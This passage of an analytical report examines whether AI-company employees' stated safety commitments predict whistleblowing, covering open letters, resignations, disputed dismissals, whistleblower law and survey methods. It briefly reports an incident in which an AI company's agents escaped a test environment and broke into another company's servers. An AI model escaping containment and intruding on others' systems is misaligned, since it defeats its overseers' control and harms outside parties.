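| Resigned in 2026 with a public warning | At least 4 | Salary and unvested shares |
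| Lost a job in 2026 after a dispute involving safety | At least 4, for contested reasons | The job, and possibly a reputation |

The number of staff who took each action falls steeply as the personal sacrifice increases, as Kaiser and Wilson's model predicts. But these counts don't account for how many staff had the opportunity to take each action. Anyone at a leading AI company could have signed the July letter, whereas few employees ever get into a dispute in which they could lose their jobs.

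### Raising concerns for a living

Some employees raise concerns because it is their job. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people. Most worked or had worked on "responsible AI" at technology companies, for example by checking products for unfairness to particular groups. Choosing such a career is a stronger sign of commitment than a survey answer.

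Most interviewees said product teams welcomed them. But few had the authority to require changes, and product managers controlled the time and money. Sam (the names are pseudonyms) remembered "this pressure to get this thing out" rather than hostility. Companies also judged teams by measures such as revenue and user numbers. James, an intern, had to look for proof that a harmful feature would cost the company more than fixing it, and never found any. He had three bosses in three months, because the company kept reorganizing its teams.

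These conditions make it personally risky to raise a safety concern. A reviewer who asks for a delay is following procedure if the company requires an ethics review before every launch, but without that requirement, colleagues who miss a deadline can blame the person who asked. Sam said it was risky to be loud about slowing a product down because doing so was "not built into the process." Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, expected that he would one day find a serious problem just before a launch and have to be the whistleblower, with no protection. He quit because of that prospect, before it happened, so a study of staff who had witnessed a serious problem would leave him out.

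Many interviewees thought people from marginalized groups faced more of this pressure. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several companies, said such people were often the most invested in the work, and she felt obliged to speak up whenever she thought something terrible was happening. If the most committed people also face the most difficulty, the two effects can cancel out. In Kaiser and Wilson's model, someone whose commitment and difficulty are both one point higher is no more likely to act. A study that measured only commitment would then find no link with behavior, even though commitment mattered.

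Kate, another interviewee, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" at work and instead told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. A researcher who searched meeting notes for ethical objections would therefore miss hers.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 who took part refused to be recorded. The sample may therefore lack the most frightened employees. It can't show how often ethics workers stay silent, but it is better evidence of how the risk they face arises. A few interviewees worked at companies that required impact assessments at the start of a project. They usually supported the requirement because it takes some of the burden off the person who raises an ethical question.

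### Signing a letter

A signature on an open letter is both a stated commitment and an act. How much the signer risks depends on whom the letter opposes and how many other people sign.

In 2018, Google employees petitioned the company to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI. According to press reports at the time, about 4,000 employees signed and about a dozen resigned, so at most about one signatory in 330 quit. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract, so most signatories never had to decide whether to leave over it.

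In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to press counts, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within days, and nobody had to carry out the threat. Because Microsoft had offered them jobs, the employees would have given up less by leaving than most people who resign, and anyone who refused to sign would have stood out. The dispute was also about who should run the company. The letter is therefore very weak evidence of how many of those employees would resign over a skipped safety test.

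The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 had far fewer signers. They asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). Of the 13 signers, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names. Everyone had endorsed the same text, so the difference probably reflects what each had to lose more than what they believed. OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline," according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

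In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their leaders to resist Pentagon demands that Anthropic had rejected. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* notes that both companies were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had turned down, so the signers may have been opposing their own employers' plans. The organizers verified signatures but let people withhold their names. Axios (2026) reported an early count of more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. That was about 0.08% of the nearly 200,000 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and at least 0.4% of OpenAI's staff. Most people at Alphabet don't build AI models and may never have seen the letter, so the higher share at OpenAI isn't evidence that its employees cared more.

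The July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier," came after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's servers. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. By September, nearly 1,400 people had signed.

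This letter carried little risk for most of those who signed. According to CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's cofounders, and both companies responded favorably. Altman said that week that the industry might have to pace development, so an OpenAI engineer who signed was agreeing with the company's leaders. Meta declined to comment, so its employees may have been less sure how their bosses would react. A signature could therefore be stronger evidence of commitment at Meta than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

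Letters may also affect behavior by showing staff what their colleagues think. The February signers wrote that the government's strategy would work only if "none of us know where the others stand." John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who later started the AI company Thinking Machines, said the July letter helped establish "common knowledge." An engineer who recognizes 50 colleagues among the signers may find it easier to ask about a missing test. A letter could therefore lead to more reports even if signers were no more likely to report than other staff.

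### Leaving, quietly or in public

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left that spring and refused to sign. He has said the shares made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists published the terms, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested shares and released most former staff from the promise.

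Kokotajlo kept his shares, but when he made his decision he expected to lose them. The expected loss matters more than the actual one for predicting whether someone will speak up. His case is among the clearest of someone at an AI company accepting a large sacrifice for the freedom to speak.

The exit terms also make earlier departures hard to interpret, because a person who left in protest might have signed and kept quiet. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had gone from about 30 people to about 16 working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can. He told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak for everyone who had left, but suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was not ready for AGI. If his estimate was right, almost half of a highly committed group left within months, a far higher rate than among the Maven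 signatories. But most left without a public warning, and a person gives up much less by moving quietly to another job than by accusing a former employer.

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, did complain publicly that the team had been "struggling for compute," according to Lawfare. OpenAI had pledged 20% of its computing power to the team, whose task was to find ways to control AI more capable than people. Leike resigned in May 2024 after disagreeing with the company's leaders for some time, according to a second Fortune article (2024). Counting only the resignation would miss those earlier disagreements. Leike joined Anthropic the same month. A junior engineer who criticizes an employer may not find another job as quickly as a well-known researcher often can.

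Four AI employees left their jobs with public warnings in 2026. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril." Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions," a direct comment on the gap between stated values and conduct. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that she feared the ads could manipulate users.

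In September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, a more senior colleague, publicly agreed with Coxon that staff thought AI could kill everyone. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* reports that Hubinger put the chance at under 10% over the next decade and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping control of AI far more capable than people. He later added that the company's risk report described the danger from present models as small. A survey question about extinction risk might not have distinguished the two men, who expressed similar fears, but Coxon resigned while Hubinger spoke out and kept his job.

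David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public in October. In three and a half years there, he had led the drafting of its current rules for managing dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 releases. He argued in an essay in The Atlantic that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted standards like those of nuclear power plants. WBHP's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and pointed to its pause in training its most advanced models.

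General attitudes predict conduct over years better than they predict a single act, and Robinson's career fits that pattern. He worked on safety and eventually resigned, but if he already held these views during the earlier launches, anyone who expected him to quit over the next one would have been repeatedly wrong. He may also have changed his mind gradually, or hoped until near the end that he could improve the culture from inside.

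*OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that a less charitable commenter proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. This information would help a forecaster because wealth makes it easier to give a warning, though it doesn't make the warning insincere.

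Departures with no stated reason are even harder to classify. The Next Web describes the exit of OpenAI's safety head, Heidecke, as part of a two-year series of departures and reorganizations. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Someone who leaves after a reorganization may be protesting, looking for a better job or out of a role. James's experience of having three bosses suggests that reorganizations can also weaken internal reporting, because an engineer may no longer know which manager would take her seriously.

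### Dismissals with two explanations

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI says it investigated and found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. The company first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," in a statement quoted in part in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI later called this a breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what the information was.

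Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives more of their account. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July incident, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers wrote in a joint letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

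Both accounts could be partly true. A person might break a confidentiality rule because they think safety requires it, and a company might enforce that rule more strictly against a critic than against others. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but he argued that the public needed to know what kind of information could justify such a drastic step. It would also help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed other employees for similar breaches unrelated to safety.

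Earlier in the year, OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, which she called "absolutely false." Here too, outsiders can't tell whether her objection contributed to her dismissal. A researcher who coded all four cases as retaliation, or excluded all four, would be accepting one side's account.

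Colleagues who don't know which account is right may still become more cautious. The three researchers wrote that they feared what the company said about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. Some staff may conclude that talking to an outside evaluator is dangerous even when it is part of their job. They would report fewer concerns even though they cared just as much about safety.

### What company rules and contracts protect

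OpenAI first published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and announced a revised version in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) says the policy forbids retaliation and protects reports to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. Staff can also report anonymously through a 24-hour line. These provisions should make reporting less risky, at least for employees who trust them.

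OpenAI's own legal, compliance, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, although some may go to a committee of the board. Transformer criticized this arrangement in the policy's earlier version because the lawyers who receive a complaint may also have to defend the company against it. Most OpenAI staff also work "at will," so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and they could lose large future payouts. In 2024, Senator Schatz's office published a letter asking whether OpenAI itself banned retaliation and offered reporting channels, as it required its suppliers to do.

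The policy distinguishes raising a concern from revealing a trade secret, which remains forbidden except in legally protected disclosures. The distinction is clear when an engineer calls her manager or sells code to a competitor, but much less clear when she talks to an outside evaluator such as METR, which is neither part of the company nor a government agency. Evidence of a safety problem often contains technical details that the company considers secret. An engineer can reduce her risk by describing a missing test without attaching the test records, but this makes her report easier to dismiss.

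Contracts can restrict people long after they leave a company. When Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical book about the company, its owner, Meta, used an arbitration clause to stop her from promoting it. Transformer reports that on stage in London in late 2025, she gestured to the other speaker to answer whenever the conversation approached the subject. Her case didn't concern the safety of an AI model, but AI staff who sign similar clauses can see what might happen to them.

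### When the danger is legal

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers public and private employees who report a violation of any law to a government agency or within their company. The engineer would probably have protection if her company had lied to a regulator about the missing test, but she might have none under this section if it had skipped a test that no law required.

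California narrowed that gap with SB 53, a law on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It protects certain employees who reasonably believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A model that helps people make biological weapons could qualify. Large developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish, so skipping a test they committed to in a framework could break the law.

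But SB 53 covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. It protects reports to senior colleagues or the authorities, but not to journalists. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed, defined employees more broadly. The table shows how the main laws and proposals might apply to the engineer.

| Law or proposal | What it protects | The missing test |
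|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Reports that someone broke a law | Covered if skipping or hiding it was illegal |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of catastrophic danger or of breaches of SB 53 | Possibly covered, depending on her job and the danger |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Reports of breaches of EU law | Covered if it broke an EU rule, such as one in the AI Act |
| US laws on financial reporting | Reports of financial wrongdoing | Covered if the company misled investors about it |
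| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A federal bill introduced in 2025 | No protection unless it becomes law |

Some laws already cover dangers that don't involve breaking a rule. Bullock and Arnold cite an Illinois law that protects employees who believe in good faith that an activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety. A federal law uses similar wording for government staff. Bullock and Arnold warn against protecting only those who report a breach of company policy, since a company could then reduce its exposure by promising less. When Transformer discussed the federal AI bill in late 2025, the bill seemed unlikely to pass soon because the Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI and had shown little interest in new federal rules.

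Even a law that protects reports of danger may not cover what worries AI staff. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst, told Transformer that public health might cover some catastrophic risks but would less clearly cover the risk of overly persuasive AI. Hitzig objected to advertising and Robinson to a culture of rushing. Neither complaint clearly fits a legal category, because each concerns conduct that may be lawful and harm that may come gradually. The engineer who found the missing test is better placed because she can point to a specific document, date and danger.

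### Did their commitments predict what they did?

Many of the people in this record had shown concern about safety before they acted. Leike led a safety team and had long disagreed with management. Robinson wrote safety rules, and the three researchers fired in October worked on safety. Some also acted more than once. Fortune lists five former OpenAI employees who joined both a court brief and an open letter against the company's plan to end its nonprofit's control. Two of them, Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, had also signed the "Right to Warn" letter. We would expect repeated action on Kaiser and Wilson's account, because a strongly committed person should do several things that others avoid.

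Another explanation for the repetition is that speaking out once may have made people more likely to do it again, even if their commitment stayed the same. Someone who has left a company and criticized it in public has already faced most of the consequences, so signing a second letter carries much less risk than signing the first. They have also met lawyers, journalists and other former employees who may invite them to sign the next one.

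The larger problem is that nobody knows how many of Robinson's colleagues shared his concern but did nothing publicly, and his essay doesn't help us estimate the number. Suppose ten employees, including Robinson, had worked closely enough on OpenAI's launches to judge them and believed they were too rushed. Then one in ten of the worried employees resigned with a public warning. If 150 believed it, fewer than one in a hundred did.

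The July letter allows a rough check of whether signing predicts public resignation. Of the four people who resigned publicly in 2026, only Coxon and Robinson did so after the letter appeared. Even if both had signed it, they would make up only about one in 700 signers, so a prediction that any given signer would resign publicly would nearly always have been wrong. A list of public resignations can't rule out that signers are more likely than their colleagues to ask awkward questions in meetings.

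Internal successes are just as hard to see. OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September because, according to its head of safety systems, the model fell short of the company's standards. Employees must have run the tests and reported the bad results, and perhaps one of them had to insist. If so, that person did what the engineer is considering, and it worked, but no public count of whistleblowers will include them. A record of letters and resignations overrepresents cases in which people felt the company hadn't listened.

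Staying doesn't show that a commitment was empty either. Hubinger can argue for caution inside Anthropic in a way that Coxon no longer can. A researcher could test whether people stay to have influence by asking them in advance what would make them leave and what they expect to change by staying, then checking a year later. If an employee named a limit, watched the company cross it and stayed without objecting, that would be much stronger evidence of an empty commitment than staying alone.

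Companies could supply part of the missing record by publishing how many internal reports they receive and what happens to each one. The AI Whistleblower Initiative wants them to do this, but as of late 2025 OpenAI had not committed to it. These figures would show some of the reports that succeeded, but not how many people saw a problem and kept quiet.

An investigation of a single incident could get closer to that number. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the July incident, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when the victim told it. If employees missed the signs, there were no witnesses, and their silence isn't evidence of how committed they were. If some noticed, the company's logs and messages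 might show who they were, whom they told and what answer they got.

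## How much an attitude survey reveals about safety at an AI company

An attitude survey can help a company judge whether anybody will report a skipped test, even if it is a poor guide to which engineer will. For safety, it usually matters more that somebody reports the problem than who does.

### The chance that one witness escalates

The figures in this illustration are assumptions. Suppose that 10% of the people who witness a safety problem escalate it, and that they are the 10% with the strongest underlying tendency to do so. Suppose also that commitment scores from a survey correlate at 0.30 with this tendency, and that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

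Under these assumptions, about 14% of witnesses in the more committed half of the staff escalate, compared with 6% in the other half. The more committed half therefore accounts for about seven in ten of the people who escalate, though most witnesses in that half don't. Even in the most committed tenth, only about 22% would.

An analyst who compared exact survey scores with a company's record of who had escalated concerns would find a correlation of about 0.18 instead of 0.30, because a yes-or-no record doesn't show how close each silent person came to acting.

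A correlation of 0.30 is also on the high side for a general question about values. Among federal employees, the correlation between concern for others and reporting is roughly 0.13. With that correlation, the two rates would be about 12% and 8%.

### The chance that anyone does

If n people witness the same problem and each independently has a chance p of escalating it, the chance that at least one of them does is

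1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Who the witnesses are | Chance for each | At least one of 3 | At least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the more committed half | 14% | 36% | 95% |
| A mixture | 10% | 27% | 88% |
| All from the less committed half | 6% | 17% | 71% |

Twenty witnesses from the less committed half will probably include somebody who escalates the problem, whereas three from the more committed half probably will not.

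In this example, the number of witnesses matters more than their commitment. Increasing the number of mixed witnesses from three to 20 raises the chance that someone raises a concern by 61 percentage points, while replacing the original three with committed ones raises it by nine. A company might therefore learn of more problems by letting more people see its test results than by hiring people with stronger values.

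But witnesses at the same company rarely decide independently. If a colleague loses a job after speaking up, everyone who hears about it may become more cautious at the same time. Suppose each witness has a 19% chance of escalating in calm times and a 1% chance after such a dismissal, and that the two situations are equally common. The average is still 10%. With 20 witnesses, it is almost certain that at least one escalates in calm times, but the chance is only 18% after a dismissal. The overall chance is therefore about 58%, compared with 88% if the witnesses decided independently.

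When a company restricts access to test records for security reasons, three people may be in a position to notice a gap instead of 20. Rules against discussing results with other teams can also keep those three from finding out that they share a worry. In the engineer's case, perhaps only she, one colleague and her manager have opened the records, and her manager has already signed the summary. That leaves two people who might escalate. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 19%.

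People also wait for one another to raise a concern. If 20 people witness a problem, each may assume that someone more senior has already told the head of safety. If this cuts each person's chance of escalating from 10% to 2%, the chance that at least one of them escalates is 33%, about the same as with four witnesses who each have a 10% chance.

### Safety climate and accidents

Research on safety climate is closer to what a company wants to know, because it compares survey answers with accidents. The survey items are mainly about the workplace rather than the respondent's own values. A typical one is "Safety is given a high priority by management."

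As in the whistleblowing research, it matters whether the attitude or the accident came first. A worker who has just seen a colleague break a leg may decide that management doesn't care about safety.

Christian and colleagues did not separate the two in their meta-analysis of 90 studies, but Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) did in *Safety Climate and Injuries*. Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2018), in *Safety climate and safety outcomes*, covered a more varied set of 120 samples with 81,213 people, but only individuals' perceptions. In the table, a negative correlation means that people or groups who rated their workplace's safety climate more highly tended to have fewer accidents or injuries.

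| Meta-analysis | Whose perceptions | When the survey took place | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Individuals' | Not separated | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | Groups' | Not separated | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Individuals' | After the injuries | −0.16 |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups' | After the injuries | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups' | Before the injuries | −0.24 |
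| Jiang and colleagues | Individuals' | Not separated | −0.14 |

The correlation of −0.24 is the most relevant for prediction. It means a group's climate score accounts for about 6% of the variation in later injuries. The estimate comes from only 11 samples, and the results varied so much that there may be no link in some workplaces.

Beus and colleagues found too few studies to calculate a similar figure for individuals' perceptions. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest it would be small. Their correlation with accidents was about 0.13 closer to zero when the survey came first, a difference nearly as large as the average correlation. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found the opposite, with a correlation of −0.35 in six studies that surveyed people first and −0.22 in 25 that surveyed them afterward. But Clarke combined individual and group results, which may explain the difference.

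Survey answers also become less predictive over time. Beus and colleagues found that the link between survey answers and injuries was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period after the survey. An AI company that surveys its staff every January and releases a model in November may be relying on answers that no longer describe the workplace.

How well a survey predicts safety also depends on its questions. Of the aspects of climate that Beus and colleagues compared, management's perceived commitment to safety was the most dependable predictor of later injuries, with a correlation of −0.30. Jiang and colleagues found that questions tailored to an industry were more closely related to safe behavior than general ones, as the compatibility principle would suggest, but general questions were more closely related to near misses and other adverse events.

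None of this proves that a better safety climate prevents accidents. *Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) covered 48 studies, including five on safety climate or culture. All five reported fewer accidents or similar harms where climate was better, but every study in the review was observational, and more than 80% had a moderate or high risk of bias.

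The accident counts are also unreliable. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline. A company where people are afraid to speak may record few injuries and look safe, which would hide some of the link between climate and accidents. An AI company's incident log could also be missing incidents that staff were afraid to report.

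### Why shared perceptions may tell more than personal values

Both meta-analyses that compared group and individual perceptions found that group perceptions were more strongly related to accidents. One reason is that averaging removes some of the noise in individual answers. One engineer may rate her team's climate poorly because she had an argument that morning, and another may rate it well because he tends to rate everything well. If, for example, real differences between teams account for only a fifth of the variation in individual answers, they account for about five-sixths of the variation in team averages based on 20 answers each.

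People are also more likely to agree with each other when they are describing something real. If 18 of 20 engineers say their manager ignores missing results, he probably does.

Beus and colleagues could not rule out that group perceptions were more closely related to injuries simply because injuries are rare for any one person but more common in a group. Injury counts therefore differ more between groups, which makes a correlation easier to detect. Christian and colleagues found that individual and group perceptions were almost equally related to safe behavior (0.49 and 0.51), so the advantage of group perceptions may be specific to accidents.

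There is less evidence on personal values. Beus and colleagues found that individuals' own attitudes to safety correlated at only −0.09 with past injuries, while their perceptions of the safety climate correlated at −0.16. The two correlations were the same among groups, but the one for attitudes came from four very small samples. No meta-analysis cited here compares how well values and perceptions predict later accidents.

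Still, a company has good reason to ask AI staff what they see around them as well as what they believe. If it asks an engineer only about her own values, it learns about one person who might raise a concern. Asking whether she thinks senior staff would delay a release also gives it information about a condition that affects everyone who might raise one. She may answer that question more frankly because it isn't about her own virtue.

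The accident research may not transfer well to AI. Construction workers who ignore a hazard may be hurt themselves, while an unsafe model mostly endangers people outside the company. Serious AI incidents are also too rare for a company to compare teams by counting them. It could count smaller failures instead, such as late tests or missing approvals, but nobody knows how well these predict serious incidents.

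### What distorts the answers

Staff at a company that advertises its concern for safety know which answer sounds good. If 95% of them choose "agree" or "strongly agree," their answers will be too similar to predict who raises concerns, even if their real commitment varies a lot. Anonymity makes staff less likely to exaggerate to impress others, but it doesn't stop them from overestimating their own commitment.

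Many employees also doubt that a survey is anonymous. If a company breaks down its results by team, job and year of hiring, an engineer who is the only new member of a team of six can easily tell that her manager could identify her. An outside organization can run the survey and withhold results for small groups, but withholding them also hides problems that affect only one small team.

An attitude survey can mislead if the employees who don't answer differ from those who do. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 are afraid to raise concerns. If 30% of the fearful employees and 70% of the others answer, the company will receive 90 answers from fearful employees and 490 from the rest. About 16% of respondents will be afraid, roughly half the true figure of 30%. The survey could also overstate the problem if angry employees are especially keen to answer.

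Survey results can improve when staff who distrust management leave, even if the company hasn't improved. Suppose 60 people on a safety team of 100 trust management and 40 don't. If 15 of the 40 leave and the company replaces them with newcomers who trust management, the score rises from 60% to 75% although nobody has changed their mind. The newcomers may just not have seen anything go wrong yet. Research on accidents has a similar problem. A study of building workers in Ethiopia, *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, notes that it could not include people who had left because of an injury.

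An AI company can reduce this problem by surveying people as they leave and by reporting separately on staff who answered both this year and last. It may still be difficult to persuade departing staff to answer candidly if they hope for a reference or have signed a promise not to criticize the company.

### Asking without learning who answered yes

Researchers can estimate how common a sensitive act is without finding out which respondents did it. Suppose 30% of a company's 400 engineers saw a safety problem in the past year and told nobody, and the company wants to estimate that share.

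In a list experiment, researchers randomly split the engineers into two groups of 200. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week," and each person says only how many are true. The other group sees the same four plus "I saw a safety problem and told nobody." If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, the difference of 0.3 means about 30% of the second group stayed silent about a problem. Researchers can't tell which statements were true for anyone in that group, unless the person answered zero or five.

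Randomized response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, uses chance to hide each person's answer. In one version, every engineer privately flips a coin. Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly, so a yes doesn't prove that the engineer's true answer is yes. About 200 of the 400 engineers will get heads and say yes. If 260 say yes in total, then about 60 of the roughly 200 who answered honestly said yes, which again gives 30%.

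Both methods make the estimate less precise. With 400 engineers, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points for the list experiment and nine for the coin method, compared with four or five for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. A list experiment at a small AI company could produce an estimate of 30% when the true figure was anywhere from 10% to 50%.

They also depend on people following the instructions. An engineer who gets heads may refuse to say she kept quiet about a problem if she didn't, and such refusals would make silence look rarer than it is. Others may suspect the company can see the result, especially if they flip the coin on a company computer.

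The 30% is a share of all engineers, including those who saw no problem. If a separate question shows that half of the engineers saw a problem, then 60% of those who saw one told nobody. Neither method reveals who stayed silent, so a company can't use either to match individual answers with later conduct. Researchers with a very large sample could still estimate whether silence was less common among people with high commitment scores.

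### Weak questions and stronger ones

"I care about safety" is a weak survey item because it is easy to agree with and doesn't mention any action. A stronger item is "In the past year, did you see a safety problem, whom did you tell, and what happened?" The answers record whether people had something to report, whether they told a teammate or senior staff, and whether the company responded.

The invented answers below come from 200 engineers, 190 of whom also said that they cared about safety.

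| Answer to the stronger question | Engineers |
|---|---|
| Saw no problem | 140 |
| Saw one and told nobody | 24 |
| Told only their manager or team | 27 |
| Told someone more senior or used a formal channel | 9 |

The weak item suggests that 95% of staff are committed. The stronger one shows that of the 60 staff who witnessed a problem, 24 (40%) told nobody and 9 (15%) escalated it. If the 36 who told someone also say that the company fixed the problem in only ten cases, managers will know that getting more people to speak up isn't enough. A log of reports would miss the 24 who told nobody, and a question like Movchan's, which asks whether people had ever kept quiet, wouldn't measure how many concerns they had raised.

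Other items can improve in the same way.

| Weak item | Stronger item |
|---|---|
| "Management values safety." | "When did your manager last delay work for a safety reason?" |
| "I feel free to speak up." | "What happened to the last person you know who raised a concern?" |
| "I would report a serious problem." | "If a required test had no result a week before release, whom would you tell first?" |

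People may answer these questions inaccurately because they forget, or because saying they kept quiet about a concern means admitting a failure and perhaps a breach of company rules. A company should therefore compare the answers with its own records where it can do so without identifying anyone.

A company that asks detailed questions also has a responsibility to read the answers promptly, because an anonymous respondent might describe a danger in a model that is about to go on sale. The reader needs to be someone outside the management chain, and respondents need a way to provide more details without giving their names.

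### What outside ratings measure

Customers, regulators and job applicants rarely see a company's staff survey, but they can see ratings by outside groups. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators. Three of these concern whistleblowing: the openness of the company's policy, the policy's quality, and the company's reporting culture and track record. They count toward a broader grade for governance and accountability, in which Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+. Seven reviewers set the grades and chose how much weight to give each indicator, so a company's grade can't be read as the probability that an employee will speak up.

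The indicator for culture and track record comes closest of the three to measuring conduct. It made a difference for Meta. The institute considered Meta's written policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. But the evidence for this indicator has to come mostly from cases that became public, and a company that silences its staff effectively may have fewer of these than one where people feel able to complain. The index also used evidence only up to June 3, 2026, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that fall.

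Much of the remaining evidence comes from the companies themselves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the grades are based largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. Five of the nine companies also completed the institute's survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

In a previous edition of that survey, the Future of Life Institute asked 16 questions about whistleblowing, including who may investigate, which concerns the policy covers, whether staff can report anonymously and how soon they must get a reply. Some answers differed in ways that could matter to the engineer. OpenAI and xAI said they had no specific deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report, while another company said its staff could go to regulators if it missed its deadlines. The questions did not cover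 how many reports a company had received, how many had led to a change, or what had happened to the people who made them.

A company's answers can also change between rounds. In an earlier round, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that investigations needed management's approval, that staff could not report anonymously and that its policy explicitly prohibited five forms of retaliation. In the later round, it said that investigations were independent, that staff could report anonymously and that its policy listed none of the forms of retaliation named in the question. The company may have rewritten its policy, or a different person may have filled in the form.

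Other ratings are narrower. AIWI has rated how openly companies publish their whistleblowing policies and the outcomes of reports, but it warns that this rating doesn't cover the quality of the reporting system, the culture or past retaliation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks at between 8% and 34%. It assessed what the documents commit each company to do, so a company could raise its score by publishing a better document without changing what it does. The paper acknowledges that practice may differ from the published plans.

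Published rules are still worth rating, not least because a lawyer can quote them if the company breaks them. Nobody seems to have tested whether companies with better ratings have fewer employees who see a problem and stay silent. With only nine companies, the correlation would have to be about 0.67 or stronger to be statistically significant.

### A study that could settle the question

To find out whether stated commitments predict who raises safety concerns, researchers would have to record staff members' commitments first, identify without relying on self-reports which of them later witnessed a problem, and verify what each witness did. They would also have to withhold individual answers from the employer.

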